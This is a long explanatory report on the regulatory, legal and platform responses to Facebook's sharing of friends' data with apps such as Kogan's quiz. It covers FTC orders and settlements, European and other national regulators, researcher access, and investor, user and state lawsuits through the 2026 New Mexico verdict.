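Google announced its own restrictions in October 2018, after an internal review called Project Strobe found a bug in Google+, the company's social network. Users could let an app see the public parts of their friends' profiles. The bug also gave the app details that friends had shared only with the user, much as Facebook had designed its API to do.

Google estimated that the bug affected up to 500,000 accounts and that as many as 438 apps might have used the API. It reported no evidence that any developer had exploited the bug, but it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it couldn't confirm which users the bug had affected. As with Facebook's investigation, the missing records make the lack of evidence less reassuring.

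In the same announcement, Google limited Gmail access to apps that directly improved email, such as email programs, backup services and tools for managing customers. Their developers had to accept new limits on using the data and undergo security assessments. Google also stopped giving Android apps data about whom a user had recently been in touch with, which had been available along with the contact list, and restricted access to call logs and text messages.

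These limits depend on what an app is for. A quiz can no longer read Ruth's email, but an approved email program can still read it, including everything Omar has written to her. That is hard to avoid, since an email program that couldn't show her his messages would be useless.

Apple's rules focus on how developers use address books. In June 2018 it banned them from building databases from people's contacts, whether for their own use or for sale. An app may message a user's contacts only if the user chooses each recipient individually, and Apple forbids a "Select All" button. This rule addresses a common trick in which an app persuades new users to invite everyone they know.

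For years, though, an iPhone user could only give an app the whole address book or nothing. Since iOS 18, released in September 2024, Apple has let people choose which contacts an app can see. If Ruth wants to find Omar on a new messaging service, she can share his entry and leave out Jess's and Tom's.

This is an improvement because most people need only a few contacts in any given app, and the contacts they leave out lose no privacy. But Ruth still chooses for Omar without his knowledge. Facebook's mutual-user rule protects him better, but it wouldn't work for an address book. Ruth's phone can't check whether her plumber has agreed to anything, and many apps use contacts to find people who aren't yet connected there.

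### What researchers lost

Many academics had used Facebook's APIs to study how news, rumors and political messages spread. When Facebook restricted access to pages and groups in April 2018, researchers had to apply for access as if they were developers of consumer apps, and many of their tools stopped working.

Most of these researchers wanted different data from the kind Kogan had collected, such as the number of reactions to posts on a politician's public page. Such a page is meant for anyone to read, and counting reactions doesn't require access to readers' friends. Facebook had reason to be wary of academics, since Kogan was one, but restricting both kinds of data together protected few people like Omar and made Facebook harder to study when public concern about it was at its height.

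Researchers still had CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook had bought in 2016. It showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and journalists used it heavily too. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more in some respects, including comments. But researchers must apply for access and face tighter limits on exporting data, and most news organizations don't qualify.

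The controls have some justification. Public posts can contain sensitive details about private individuals, and a researcher who downloads millions of them creates another copy that could leak. A secure environment reduces that risk, but it also lets the company under study decide what researchers can see, and outsiders may have no independent data for checking what the company provides.

Facebook's clearest use of privacy as a poor excuse came in 2021, when it disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University. They had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook cited its duties under its settlement with the FTC, but Samuel Levine, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had also objected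 that the extension collected information about advertisers and others who hadn't consented, but an advertiser paying to reach voters has much less claim to privacy than someone whose page likes were collected through a friend's app.

### Privacy as a pretext against competitors

Developers made a similar complaint about competition. Many had built products on friends' data because Facebook encouraged them to, and some of those products competed with Facebook's own. Swift reported in 2019 that developers and congressional investigators were questioning whether the platform changes had broken antitrust law.

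The Justice Department's account of how advertising spending figured in decisions about access gave some support to the suspicion. If friends' data was too sensitive for apps to have, buying advertising did not make it less sensitive. The same objection applies to the whitelist.

In an antitrust case filed in December 2020, the FTC alleged that Facebook had made access to its APIs conditional on developers not competing with it, and had cut off promising rivals. Judge James Boasberg rejected that part of the case in 2021. He wrote that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors, and that the refusals the FTC complained about were too old to justify the order the agency wanted.

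That doesn't settle whether privacy was a pretext, because a refusal can be legal whatever the reason for it. Facebook's best reply is that ending access to friends' data was right even if the company also stood to gain. Omar's likes were no safer with a small competitor than with a large one, and Kogan's company was a small business that relied on the API. The benefit to Facebook is a reason to apply the rule equally to everyone, including its favored partners, rather than keep the old access.

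A privacy rule for apps also doesn't limit Facebook's own use of the data. After 2015, Facebook still had Omar's likes, friends and messages, and could use them for advertising while others couldn't. Fewer companies had his data, but from a competitor's point of view, Facebook's advantage had grown.

### How EU law reopens some access

The European Union has tried to restore some of this access by law, so that it depends less on a platform's goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers the largest platforms and search engines, gives researchers two routes:

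- **Public data:** Researchers who meet conditions on independence and data security can ask a platform directly for data that is publicly accessible on its service. They must use it to study risks to society that the law covers, such as threats to elections.
- **Non-public data:** Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their plans and credentials. If it approves them, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

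Researchers could use the second route from 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The first route has led to disputes. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

Regulators' involvement addresses the main objection to the old API. Kogan only had to register an app and tick a box, whereas a vetted researcher must explain to an authority outside the platform why the project needs the data and how it will be protected. Friends of the people in a dataset still don't give their own consent, but someone other than the platform and the researcher now considers their interests.

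Data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, raises the original problem more directly. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain the data they have provided to a company and, where technically feasible, have it sent to another. The Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, including Meta's. Since March 2024, they have had to give users, and companies that users authorize, free, continuous, real-time access to the users' data.

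This helps competitors, since people can switch services more easily if their photos and contacts come with them. But Ruth's data includes Omar's phone number and his messages to her, and an outside company can once again receive them with only her permission. Under the GDPR, portability must not harm the rights of others. In guidance adopted in 2017, European regulators interpreted this to mean that a new provider may handle other people's details for Ruth's personal use, but not for its own purposes, such as marketing to her contacts.

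The guidance is close to the idea that Ruth's consent covers only what Omar could reasonably expect. It lets her bring her address book to a new email service but forbids that service from building a profile of Omar. But as with Facebook's old developer policies, the service has the data before anyone can check whether it follows the rule.

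## What privacy regulators found and ordered

Facebook was already under an FTC consent order about friends' data when Kogan built his app in 2014. A consent order is a binding settlement that sets duties for a company, with penalties for violating them. This one limited what Facebook could tell people about the sharing but didn't forbid it. Regulators in several countries took action after the scandal in 2018, when most apps had already lost access to friends' data.

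### The 2012 order

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of privacy violations on eight counts. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote in his 2019 dissenting statement that the alleged violations together led people to hand over more data that Facebook could share with developers and others.

The first count was about apps that people's friends used, which could collect profile information that people had limited to "Only Friends". The FTC also alleged that Facebook had falsely promised to give apps only the data they needed, to keep personal information from advertisers, and to make people's photos inaccessible after those people left the site.

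Facebook settled without admitting any of this. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't seek one for a company's first deceptive practice. The order became final in August 2012 and gave Facebook four main duties:

- It could not misrepresent how much control users had over their information, or which outsiders could get it.
- Before sharing nonpublic information in a way that materially exceeded a user's privacy settings, it had to tell the user prominently, outside its privacy policy, and get explicit consent.
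- It had to run a privacy program that identified risks and put reasonable controls on them.
- It had to hire an independent professional to assess that program after 180 days, and then every two years for 20 years.

The consent rule had an exception that might have left Omar unprotected. Facebook didn't need his explicit consent if another user who could see the information initiated the sharing, as long as the sharing didn't materially exceed his settings. Omar had left his app settings at their defaults, which allowed the sharing, so Facebook could argue that it didn't need his explicit consent because Ruth had initiated the transfer by taking the quiz.

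That may explain why the U.S. Department of Justice didn't use the consent rule against Facebook in 2019. It relied instead on the ban on misrepresentation and the duty to run a privacy program. Facebook could have kept sharing the data and still complied with much of the order in 2012 by explaining the sharing clearly on the page where people chose their audience.

### Why the assessments missed it

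Facebook selected and paid the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to the FTC's approval. PwC had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they were adequate, and certify that they were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Only the first assessment went to the FTC automatically. Facebook kept the later ones and had ten days to supply them if the FTC asked.

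PwC certified Facebook's controls for the two years ending in February 2017, during which Facebook learned that Kogan had passed on his data. Chopra pointed out that private assessors' incentives may not always align well with the public's, which is a fair worry when the company being assessed pays the assessor.

But PwC also lacked information about Facebook's main control over developers, which was to punish those who broke its rules. The Justice Department alleged that the punishments depended partly on how much money a developer brought in, and Facebook didn't tell PwC this. An assessor could read the rules and confirm that a team enforced them without learning that profitable developers got gentler treatment.

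### Why the same conduct continued

Four months after the order took effect, Facebook removed the warning about friends' apps from its desktop privacy page. The Justice Department argued that Facebook knew or should have known this was illegal, because the FTC had charged it with the same conduct in the first count of the earlier complaint.

Chopra attributed the violations to Facebook's financial incentives. The company went public in 2012 and needed to show investors that it could make money on phones, and attracting app developers was part of the plan. The platform would have been less useful to developers if many people had blocked their friends' apps, and Chopra suggested that as many as 75% of users may have wanted tighter settings.

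That percentage is weak evidence of how many users would have blocked friends' apps. The studies behind it measured, for example, how often people limited the audience for a post or whether they had ever changed their privacy settings. People who hide posts from strangers might not bother to block a friend's birthday calendar app. But Chopra's point about incentives doesn't depend on the percentage, because Facebook had a reason to keep the control obscure even if only a tenth of users would have used it.

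The FTC was also slow to notice. It could demand documents from Facebook at any time, but it did not announce its investigation until March 2018, after the newspapers had published Wylie's account.

### The $5 billion settlement

On 24 July 2019 the government filed a complaint and a settlement together. The complaint had six counts:

1. From December 2012 to April 2014, Facebook implied that people could limit their information to friends when apps could still get it.
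2. It announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, and then let existing apps keep it for at least another year.
3. It let favored developers keep the access after that, in some cases until 2018.
4. It failed to run a reasonable privacy program, because it didn't screen developers and enforced its rules unevenly.
5. It implied to about 60 million users that facial recognition was off unless they turned it on, when it was on by default.
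6. It used phone numbers that people had provided for account security to target ads at them.

The first five were alleged violations of the 2012 order, and the last fell under the general law against deception. None of them depended on what Cambridge Analytica did, or on Kogan having shared his data with anyone.

The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019) explains the basis for the $5 billion penalty. The FTC counted about 900 million views of Facebook pages with allegedly deceptive statements and treated each view as one violation, which makes the penalty about $5.56 per violation. The legal maximum was $42,530 per violation, or roughly $38 trillion in total, which was too high to help set a realistic penalty. Courts had ordered the broadcaster Dish Network to pay $2.54 per violation in 2017, and Reader's Digest about ten cents in an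 older case.

The total was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. Even so, MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* reported that the company's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. Investors had presumably expected worse. The money went to the US Treasury, so the affected friends received none of it.

### How the new order works

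The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) came with a replacement for the 2012 order. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020, although he called the alleged conduct "stunning" and questioned whether the privacy laws were adequate. The new order lasts 20 years. Several of its parts respond directly to earlier failures:

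| Part | What Facebook must do | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer certification | Make developers state each year why they need each type of data, and cut off any type they can't justify | Developers only ticked a box |
| Enforcement | Punish developers according to the violation, regardless of their value to Facebook | Profitable developers got gentler treatment |
| Records | Log which data each developer could get, and when | Facebook couldn't trace the data |
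| Incident reports | Tell the FTC within 30 days of confirming that a developer misused data about 500 or more users | Facebook told few people about Kogan in 2015 |
| Assessor | Disclose all material facts to an assessor who tests the program independently | PwC didn't know about the uneven enforcement |

Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. For riskier products it must write down which safeguards it considered and why it rejected them.

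The order also covers Facebook's directors and Mark Zuckerberg. A privacy committee of independent directors meets at least four times a year, and it spends part of each quarterly meeting with the assessor without Facebook's managers present. Removing a member over good-faith work on the committee requires two-thirds of shareholder votes, more than Zuckerberg controls. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. He could face criminal penalties for a knowingly false certification, but he may rely on certificates from his staff and on summaries of their reports.

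These rules would have made Kogan's project much harder to hide from the FTC. They would have helped Omar less, because incident reports go to the FTC and the assessor, and the order has no general requirement to tell people when a developer misuses their data.

The new order also keeps the 2012 exception for sharing that another user initiates, and adds one for data portability. A company doesn't count as a covered third party if it receives data because a user moved it there through a portability standard. If Ruth moves her messages to another service this way, the developer rules don't apply to that service, even though Omar wrote half of the messages.

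### The majority's case and the dissents

The FTC approved the settlement 3–2 along party lines (Common Dreams, 2019). The three Republicans argued in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) that the settlement should be compared with what the FTC could realistically have won in court. The largest court award in such a case was $168 million against Dish, where the theoretical maximum was more than $727 billion. They also thought that a judge was unlikely to reorganize Facebook's board and that a trial would have delayed any new protection by years.

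Simons called the penalty all the more remarkable "given the FTC's limited authority", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law* (2019).

Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats, thought the FTC should have taken Facebook to court. She said of the settlement, "I fear it leaves the American public vulnerable." Chopra, the other, made four main objections:

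- **Data collection:** Facebook still decided for itself how much to collect, as long as it documented the decision. He compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them.
- **The penalty:** The majority hadn't estimated how much Facebook gained from the violations. In a 2012 case against Google, the FTC had obtained more than five times the company's gains.
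- **Zuckerberg:** The majority cited no sworn testimony from him or any other executive.
- **The release:** The settlement ended all claims that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations nobody had found yet.

The majority has the better argument about the size of the fine. A court might have awarded more than $168 million, but nothing in the earlier cases suggests it would have awarded $5 billion. Chopra was right that a fine below a company's gains won't deter it, but he had no estimate of those gains either.

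The release is harder to defend. Simons and colleagues replied that staff had investigated for over a year and read millions of pages, that releases are a normal part of settlement bargaining, and that the FTC could still sue over unknown deception that didn't involve the 2012 order. But because Facebook's records were poor, the commission had no good way to estimate the value of the claims it was giving up.

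The two sides also disagreed about limits on data collection. The majority said such limits were a matter for Congress, because the FTC could get only what it won in court or negotiated. Chopra answered that the commission could reopen its own order and add restrictions on collecting and using data without suing first, and that Facebook could then challenge them in an appeals court. The commission tried this four years later.

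### The 2023 proposal

In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again and formally asked Meta why it shouldn't. The changes would ban Meta from making money from data about users under 18, and from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. They would also set stricter limits on facial recognition.

The FTC said the assessor had found serious weaknesses in Meta's privacy program. This suggests that the assessments had improved, since PwC had certified the earlier program while the violations were going on.

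One of the FTC's new allegations concerned Facebook's 2018 promise to cut off an app's access to the data of anyone who hadn't used the app for three months. In July 2020, Facebook disclosed that about 5,000 developers had kept receiving some data after that limit. It gave the example of a fitness app whose user invites friends from their hometown to a workout. The app could still get data about friends who had stopped using it months before. These friends had installed the app at least once, but it was again getting people's data through someone else's use.

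Meta called the proposal a political stunt and went to court to stop it. In November 2023 and March 2024, federal judges refused to halt the proceeding, without deciding whether the changes were justified. The proposal had no force until the commission adopted it, so the terms approved in 2020 continued to apply.

### Destroying the data and the models

The FTC handled Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Nix separately from Facebook. All five commissioners voted to bring the complaint against Cambridge Analytica and to accept settlements with Kogan and Nix, according to the FTC.

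The main charge was that the app falsely promised not to collect identifiable information. Two more were about Privacy Shield, a program that let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they followed certain rules. Cambridge Analytica let its certification lapse in May 2018 but kept advertising it until at least that November.

Nobody had promised the affected friends anything, so a law against false promises couldn't easily cover them.

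The remedy did cover their data. Phillips said the order against the company requires it to destroy everything collected through the app and any work derived from it, including "any algorithms or equations". The order also permanently bans the company from using, selling or benefiting from the data. Kogan and Nix must also destroy the data and related work, and may not mislead people about how they handle personal information. None of the three was fined, although violating the orders could lead to a fine.

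In 2021, the FTC also ordered Everalbum to destroy algorithms. The photo app had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures.

The order against Cambridge Analytica was hard to enforce because the company was bankrupt and other people already had copies of the data. The order binds the company, its successors, and people who knowingly act together with it, but it might not bind someone who had received a copy years earlier and worked independently.

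### Britain

The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, about as much as the company took in revenue every six minutes. The fine was the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998, which still applied because the events took place before May 2018.

The ICO found that from 2007 to 2014 Facebook failed in its legal duties to handle people's data fairly and keep it secure. Facebook gave developers access to data without clear enough consent, including data about people who hadn't used an app but were friends with someone who had, and it didn't check the developers properly.

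Facebook appealed, arguing that the ICO had no evidence that British users' data had reached Cambridge Analytica. That is consistent with the ICO's later finding that Kogan had shared data about American voters. But the ICO's case was that Facebook had exposed people to misuse of their data, which doesn't depend on which of them a developer later profiled.

No court decided the point. Facebook also accused the ICO of bias, and in June 2019 a tribunal ordered the ICO to disclose documents about how it had reached its decision. The two sides settled that October. Facebook paid the full fine and admitted no liability.

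The ICO also prosecuted SCL Elections for ignoring an order to answer a data request in full. David Carroll, an American academic, had asked for the data the company held about him and thought its answer was incomplete. SCL pleaded guilty in January 2019 and was fined £15,000. Carroll made his request because he suspected that the company had a file on him, but most affected friends had no reason to ask.

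### Canada

Canadian regulators examined the problem long before anyone else. In 2009 the federal privacy commissioner's office found that Facebook gave developers too much data about users and their friends. Elizabeth Denham, who later led the ICO's investigation, was in charge of the Canadian one. Facebook agreed to make apps specify the data they wanted and to ask users before releasing it, including data about their friends.

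The 2010 permission screens were partly the result. They gave Ruth a clearer choice but also made her the one who approved access to Omar's data.

The federal and British Columbia commissioners investigated again after the scandal. They reported in April 2019 that 272 people in Canada had installed Kogan's app and that it might have exposed the data of more than 600,000. They found that Facebook hadn't obtained meaningful consent from either group and that its safeguards were inadequate. Facebook rejected the findings. The federal commissioner couldn't issue binding orders, so he took the company to court.

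The commissioner lost at first. In April 2023 a Federal Court judge ruled that he hadn't provided enough evidence, such as testimony from users or experts about what people understood. The judge also held that Facebook's duty to safeguard the data had ended once it gave the data to an app.

The Federal Court of Appeal reversed both conclusions in September 2024. It said the test was what a reasonable person would have understood, which a court could decide without a survey. Facebook's policies described the possible uses of friends' data so broadly that nobody could have known what they were agreeing to, and the friends had no chance to read the terms of an app they had never seen. The court also criticized Facebook for not looking further into Kogan's app after refusing his request in 2014.

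The Canadian court judged consent by what the terms would have told a reasonable reader, whereas Judge Chhabria, in California, had to pretend that users had read them. The Canadian test seems better for Omar, since even a careful reader of Facebook's policy in 2014 would have learned only that some app might collect his data for some purpose.

The court gave the parties 90 days to try to agree on a remedy. Facebook asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

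### Australia and Italy

Australia's information commissioner sued Facebook in March 2020, alleging that the company had disclosed people's data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for and had failed to protect the data. Only 53 people in Australia had installed the app, but it put the data of 311,127 at risk.

Much of the case was about whether Australian law applied to Facebook's American company. Facebook argued that it didn't do business in Australia, but the country's Federal Court rejected that argument. Facebook then tried to take the question to the High Court, but the attempt ended in 2023 when that court withdrew permission for the appeal.

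In December 2024 Meta agreed to pay A$50 million without admitting liability. People could claim if they had a Facebook account between 2 November 2013 and 17 December 2015, spent more than 30 days in Australia during that period, and either used the app or had a friend who did. Those who could show a specific loss could claim more than those who had only been worried or embarrassed. Applications were open from June to December 2025. If the money were shared equally among everyone at risk, each person would get about A$161.

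Italy's regulator fined Facebook €1 million in June 2019, also under the law in force before 2018. It counted 57 people in Italy who had used the app and another 214,077 whose data the app had collected through friends. It found no sign that Cambridge Analytica had received the Italian data, but Facebook had still disclosed it without valid consent.

### What EU law would require today

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, too late for any of these cases. If Ruth took the same quiz in Italy now, and Facebook still let apps request friends' likes, she would probably fall under the GDPR's exemption for personal activity, but Facebook and the quiz developer would each have duties to Omar.

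Both companies would need a legal basis for handling Omar's data. Consent would have to come from Omar himself, through a clear action and for a specific purpose. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance isn't valid consent, so his default settings wouldn't be either.

They might instead rely on a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against Omar's rights and what he could reasonably expect. A calendar that shows Ruth his birthday might pass this test, but a quiz that copies his likes to build political profiles almost certainly wouldn't. The rules are stricter for data that reveal political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. In 2022 the court held that these stricter rules also cover data from which someone can infer such facts, which would include many of the likes that SCL used.

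The developer would also have to tell Omar, normally within a month, that it had his data, where the data came from and why it held it. Omar could then object or ask for deletion, so this would change more for him than any of the orders above. Developers are exempt when contacting people would take disproportionate effort. A developer with 50 million names might try to claim this exemption, but if it could match those names to voter records, it would have trouble arguing that it couldn't find the people.

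Facebook would also have to share by default only the data each purpose required. Ireland's regulator applied this rule to Facebook in November 2022, over tools that let people find others by phone number or email address. Outsiders had used the tools to collect details of about 533 million people. The regulator fined Meta €265 million and ordered it to fix its practices.

The largest possible GDPR fine for a company of Facebook's size is 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. For 2018 that would have been about $2.2 billion, less than half of what the FTC obtained. The European law is stronger mainly because it gives Omar rights that don't depend on what anyone promised him.

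### Which orders changed access

| Action | Money | Effect on friends' data |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2009 | None | Apps had to ask the user before collecting it |
| FTC order, 2012 | None | Access continued, with a warning that Facebook soon removed |
| Britain, 2018 | £500,000 | No new limits |
| Italy, 2019 | €1 million | No new limits |
| FTC settlement, 2019 | $5 billion | Developers must justify access, and Facebook must keep records |
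| FTC orders against Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Nix, 2019 | None | They had to destroy the data and the models |
| Canadian appeal ruling, 2024 | None | Found the old practice unlawful and left the remedy for later |
| Australia, 2024 | A$50 million | No new limits, but affected friends could claim money |

The biggest change in access was Facebook's decision to stop giving most apps friends' data, which it made in 2013 and carried out in 2015. It isn't in the table because no regulator ordered it. Pressure from regulators may have contributed, but the internal explanation was that users shouldn't be able to give away their friends' information. The 2019 settlement made it harder for Facebook to return to careless sharing, but it would still allow some sharing of friends' data when a user initiates it.

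The fines of 2018 and 2019 punished a practice that had mostly ended, and they came too late to recover the copied data. Only the Australian settlement offered money to people whose sole connection to the app was a friend who had used it.

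## Lawsuits by investors, users and states

Investors, users and American states also sued Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. Investors had to show that Facebook had misled them about a risk to its business, and users had to show that the exposure of their data had injured them. The states mainly needed to show that Facebook had made misleading statements to consumers. New Mexico won by far the largest award.

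### A risk that had already happened

A public company has to warn investors about serious risks to its business. After Facebook learned in 2015 that Kogan had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, it still warned in its annual reports that someone "may" improperly obtain or use people's data. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, alleged in July 2019 that for more than two years Facebook had presented a real event as hypothetical.

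Such a warning can be literally true and still mislead. Suppose inspectors trace a food poisoning outbreak to a restaurant chain's kitchens, and a month later the chain warns investors that food poisoning could hurt its sales. Most readers of the warning would assume there had been no recent outbreak.

The SEC also objected to Facebook telling journalists investigating Cambridge Analytica that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. A Facebook spokesperson had told The Intercept much the same in 2017. Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations. Kint notes that the settlement drew much less attention than the $5 billion FTC penalty announced the same day.

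The SEC had questioned Zuckerberg under oath, and it released the transcript in 2022 after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The transcript showed that he had deleted a reference to Cambridge Analytica from his prepared remarks for a 2017 video. Kint finds it odd that the remarks mentioned the company that early. But the press had been writing about Cambridge Analytica's work for Trump for months, so the deletion is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg knew about the data.

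Shareholders brought a class action in California to recover their losses. Facebook's share price fell after the first reports in March 2018, and fell by almost a fifth in one day that July after the company reported slowing growth. A federal appeals court let much of the case go ahead in 2023. Facebook then asked the US Supreme Court to rule that a warning about the future isn't misleading just because it leaves out a past event.

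The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal on 22 November, concluding that it shouldn't have taken the case. That left the lower court's ruling in place without deciding who was right. Kint suggests that the Court probably dismissed the appeal because of uncertainty about what Facebook had known, and reported in August 2026 that the shareholders were still pursuing the case.

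The investors still have to prove that the hidden facts caused their losses. Facebook can point out that The Guardian had already published the core of the story in December 2015. The fall in Facebook's share price in July 2018 is especially hard to attribute to those facts, because a company's growth can slow for many reasons.

### The suit against Facebook's directors

Another group of shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors and officers in Delaware, where Facebook was incorporated. This was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The plaintiffs wanted the defendants to repay about $8 billion in fines and other costs of the scandal.

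The shareholders claimed, among other things, that the board had overpaid the FTC by billions of dollars to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The FTC majority had unintentionally given this claim some support when it defended the $5 billion settlement by arguing that a court was unlikely to award so much. But the payment also has an innocent explanation, since the settlement released Facebook from other claims and spared it a long trial.

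No court decided between these explanations. The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled after its first day, before a key board member was due to testify. The settlement was $190 million, about 2% of what the shareholders had sought.

In January 2025 the court in the case sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer. According to Kint, the judge said the evidence showed that she had used a personal email account under a pseudonym and erased messages that were probably relevant.

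### Is it an injury if nobody loses money?

Facebook users had a more basic problem, because a US federal court can hear a lawsuit only if the plaintiff has suffered a real injury. Omar hadn't lost any money when a quiz copied his likes, and he could hardly show that a political ad had harmed him. Facebook argued in 2019 that users in his position had suffered no tangible harm and so couldn't sue.

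Judge Chhabria rejected this argument in the same order in which he considered user consent. He held that an invasion of privacy is an injury in itself, even if it leads to no identity theft or other financial loss. American courts have long let people sue without proving financial loss when a stranger opens their mail or a newspaper publishes their private affairs.

He was less receptive to the users' financial theories. They argued that the disclosure put them at risk of identity theft, which he found too speculative. They also argued that it reduced the value of their data, but they hadn't plausibly alleged that they meant to sell it. If the users had needed to show a financial loss, their claims would probably have failed at this stage.

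A later Supreme Court decision, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), supports the distinction he drew. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The court held that the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other companies could sue for damages over the error, but the other 6,332 couldn't, because the error had stayed in the bureau's own files. Omar is more like the first group, since his data went to an outsider.

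Chhabria's ruling let the users' lawsuit proceed without deciding whether they should win. They still needed evidence of what Facebook had shared about them, which Facebook resisted providing. In February 2023 he sanctioned the company and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, for what he called a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the users' lawyers. He thought they were trying to make the users settle for less.

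### What users were paid

Facebook's parent company had agreed in December 2022 to pay $725 million, again without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered data sharing with many apps and business partners, so people could claim whether or not Kogan's app had accessed their profiles. They only needed to have lived in the United States and had a Facebook account at some point between May 2007 and December 2022.

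The lawyers received a quarter of the money. The administrator divided most of the rest according to how many months each claimant had kept an account. Payments began in 2025, after the last appeals, and averaged about $29. The maximum was about $38, or roughly 20 cents a month for a 15-year membership.

The formula did not depend on what data apps had collected. If Omar and Tom had joined Facebook on the same day, they would have received the same amount, even though a quiz had collected Omar's likes and Tom had turned off the app platform. That is a poor measure of harm, but a better one would have required records of which apps had taken whose data. Facebook didn't have reliable records, and trying to find them for millions of claimants might have cost more than the payments.

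### The District of Columbia and the multistate settlement

States could sue more easily because their consumer-protection laws let an attorney general sue over misleading statements without showing that each resident had suffered an injury. The District of Columbia sued Facebook under its own such law in December 2018, alleging that 852 people there had installed Kogan's app and that the app had exposed the data of more than 340,000 residents.

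The July 2025 appeal ruling revived the case and sent it back to the trial court without deciding whether Meta had misled anyone. According to Kint, the District also revived its attempt to hold Zuckerberg personally responsible.

Most states settled instead. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay them $459,293,017.80 for claims over Cambridge Analytica. The same agreement included a child-safety settlement with separate terms and a separate list of participants. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) put the child-safety money at more than $17 billion, subject to court approval. That money settled claims about addictive features and harm to young users, not claims about Kogan's data collection.

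Colorado's attorney general counted 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in the child-safety settlement, while the Cambridge Analytica payment goes to 46 states and two territories. A few jurisdictions therefore settled over child safety without joining the Cambridge Analytica part. The District is probably one of them, because it had its own lawsuit to protect, but these totals can't confirm that. New Mexico and Florida joined neither part.

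In exchange for the money, the participating states released Meta from further claims related to Cambridge Analytica, including claims based on facts not yet discovered. As with the FTC's 2019 release, nobody can reliably value such claims. *Meta uses $17bn US social media deal to turn the page* (Dinzeo, 2026) described the agreement as a way to wipe out years of lingering legal risk.

The average payment is about $9.6 million per state or territory, which looked small a month later. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Daphne Keller of Stanford, who recalled that Florida's attorney general had accused the other attorneys general of settling for peanuts. Keller thought the New Mexico verdict suggested "he may be right". It is too early to be sure, because the settling states avoided the risk of losing at trial or on appeal, and New Mexico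 may not receive any money for years.

### The trial in Santa Fe

New Mexico sued in 2021 under its Unfair Practices Act. The trial opened on 8 September 2026 and lasted about two weeks. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about goods and services and allows a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, which covers a separate child-safety case.

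The state presented 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives. Jurors also watched recorded testimony from Zuckerberg and Sandberg. The state's lawyers cited a newspaper article from 2010, the year Facebook launched Graph API v1.0, in which Zuckerberg told users, "You have control over how your information is shared."

On 25 September the jury found 26 of the 29 statements willfully deceptive. This was a civil case and the jury found Meta liable, though TechSpot's *A jury found Facebook guilty of 43 million privacy violations* used the criminal term "guilty".

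Nine of the 26 statements were about Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica, including its promised investigation of other apps. The rest dealt with its broader data practices, hate speech, misinformation, and whether it enforced its rules equally. The award therefore covered more than Cambridge Analytica. Jurors rejected the state's claims that Meta had lied about removing harmful content such as COVID-19 misinformation.

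### How 26 statements became 43 million violations

The jury counted violations by estimating how many people in New Mexico each statement could have reached. It used one audience for statements in major news outlets and another for statements through Facebook's own channels, such as its newsroom, executives' posts and earnings calls. According to Hendrix, the calculation was:

- **News outlets:** 11 statements × 2,100,000 people = 23,100,000
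- **Facebook's own channels:** 15 statements × 1,386,648 people = 20,799,720
- **Total:** 43,899,720 violations

The first audience is roughly the population of New Mexico, and the second is the estimated number of Facebook users there in 2020. The jury therefore counted every Facebook user 26 times and everyone else, including babies and people who had never used Facebook, 11 times.

At $5,000 each, the violations carried a maximum penalty of $219,498,600,000, which news reports rounded to $220 billion. Judge Mathew reduced it to $25 billion in the same judgment, though Smalley described the larger figure as the state's initial award.

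The jury also found five violations of a ban on "unconscionable" practices, meaning those that take grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge or ability. These violations could add at most $25,000.

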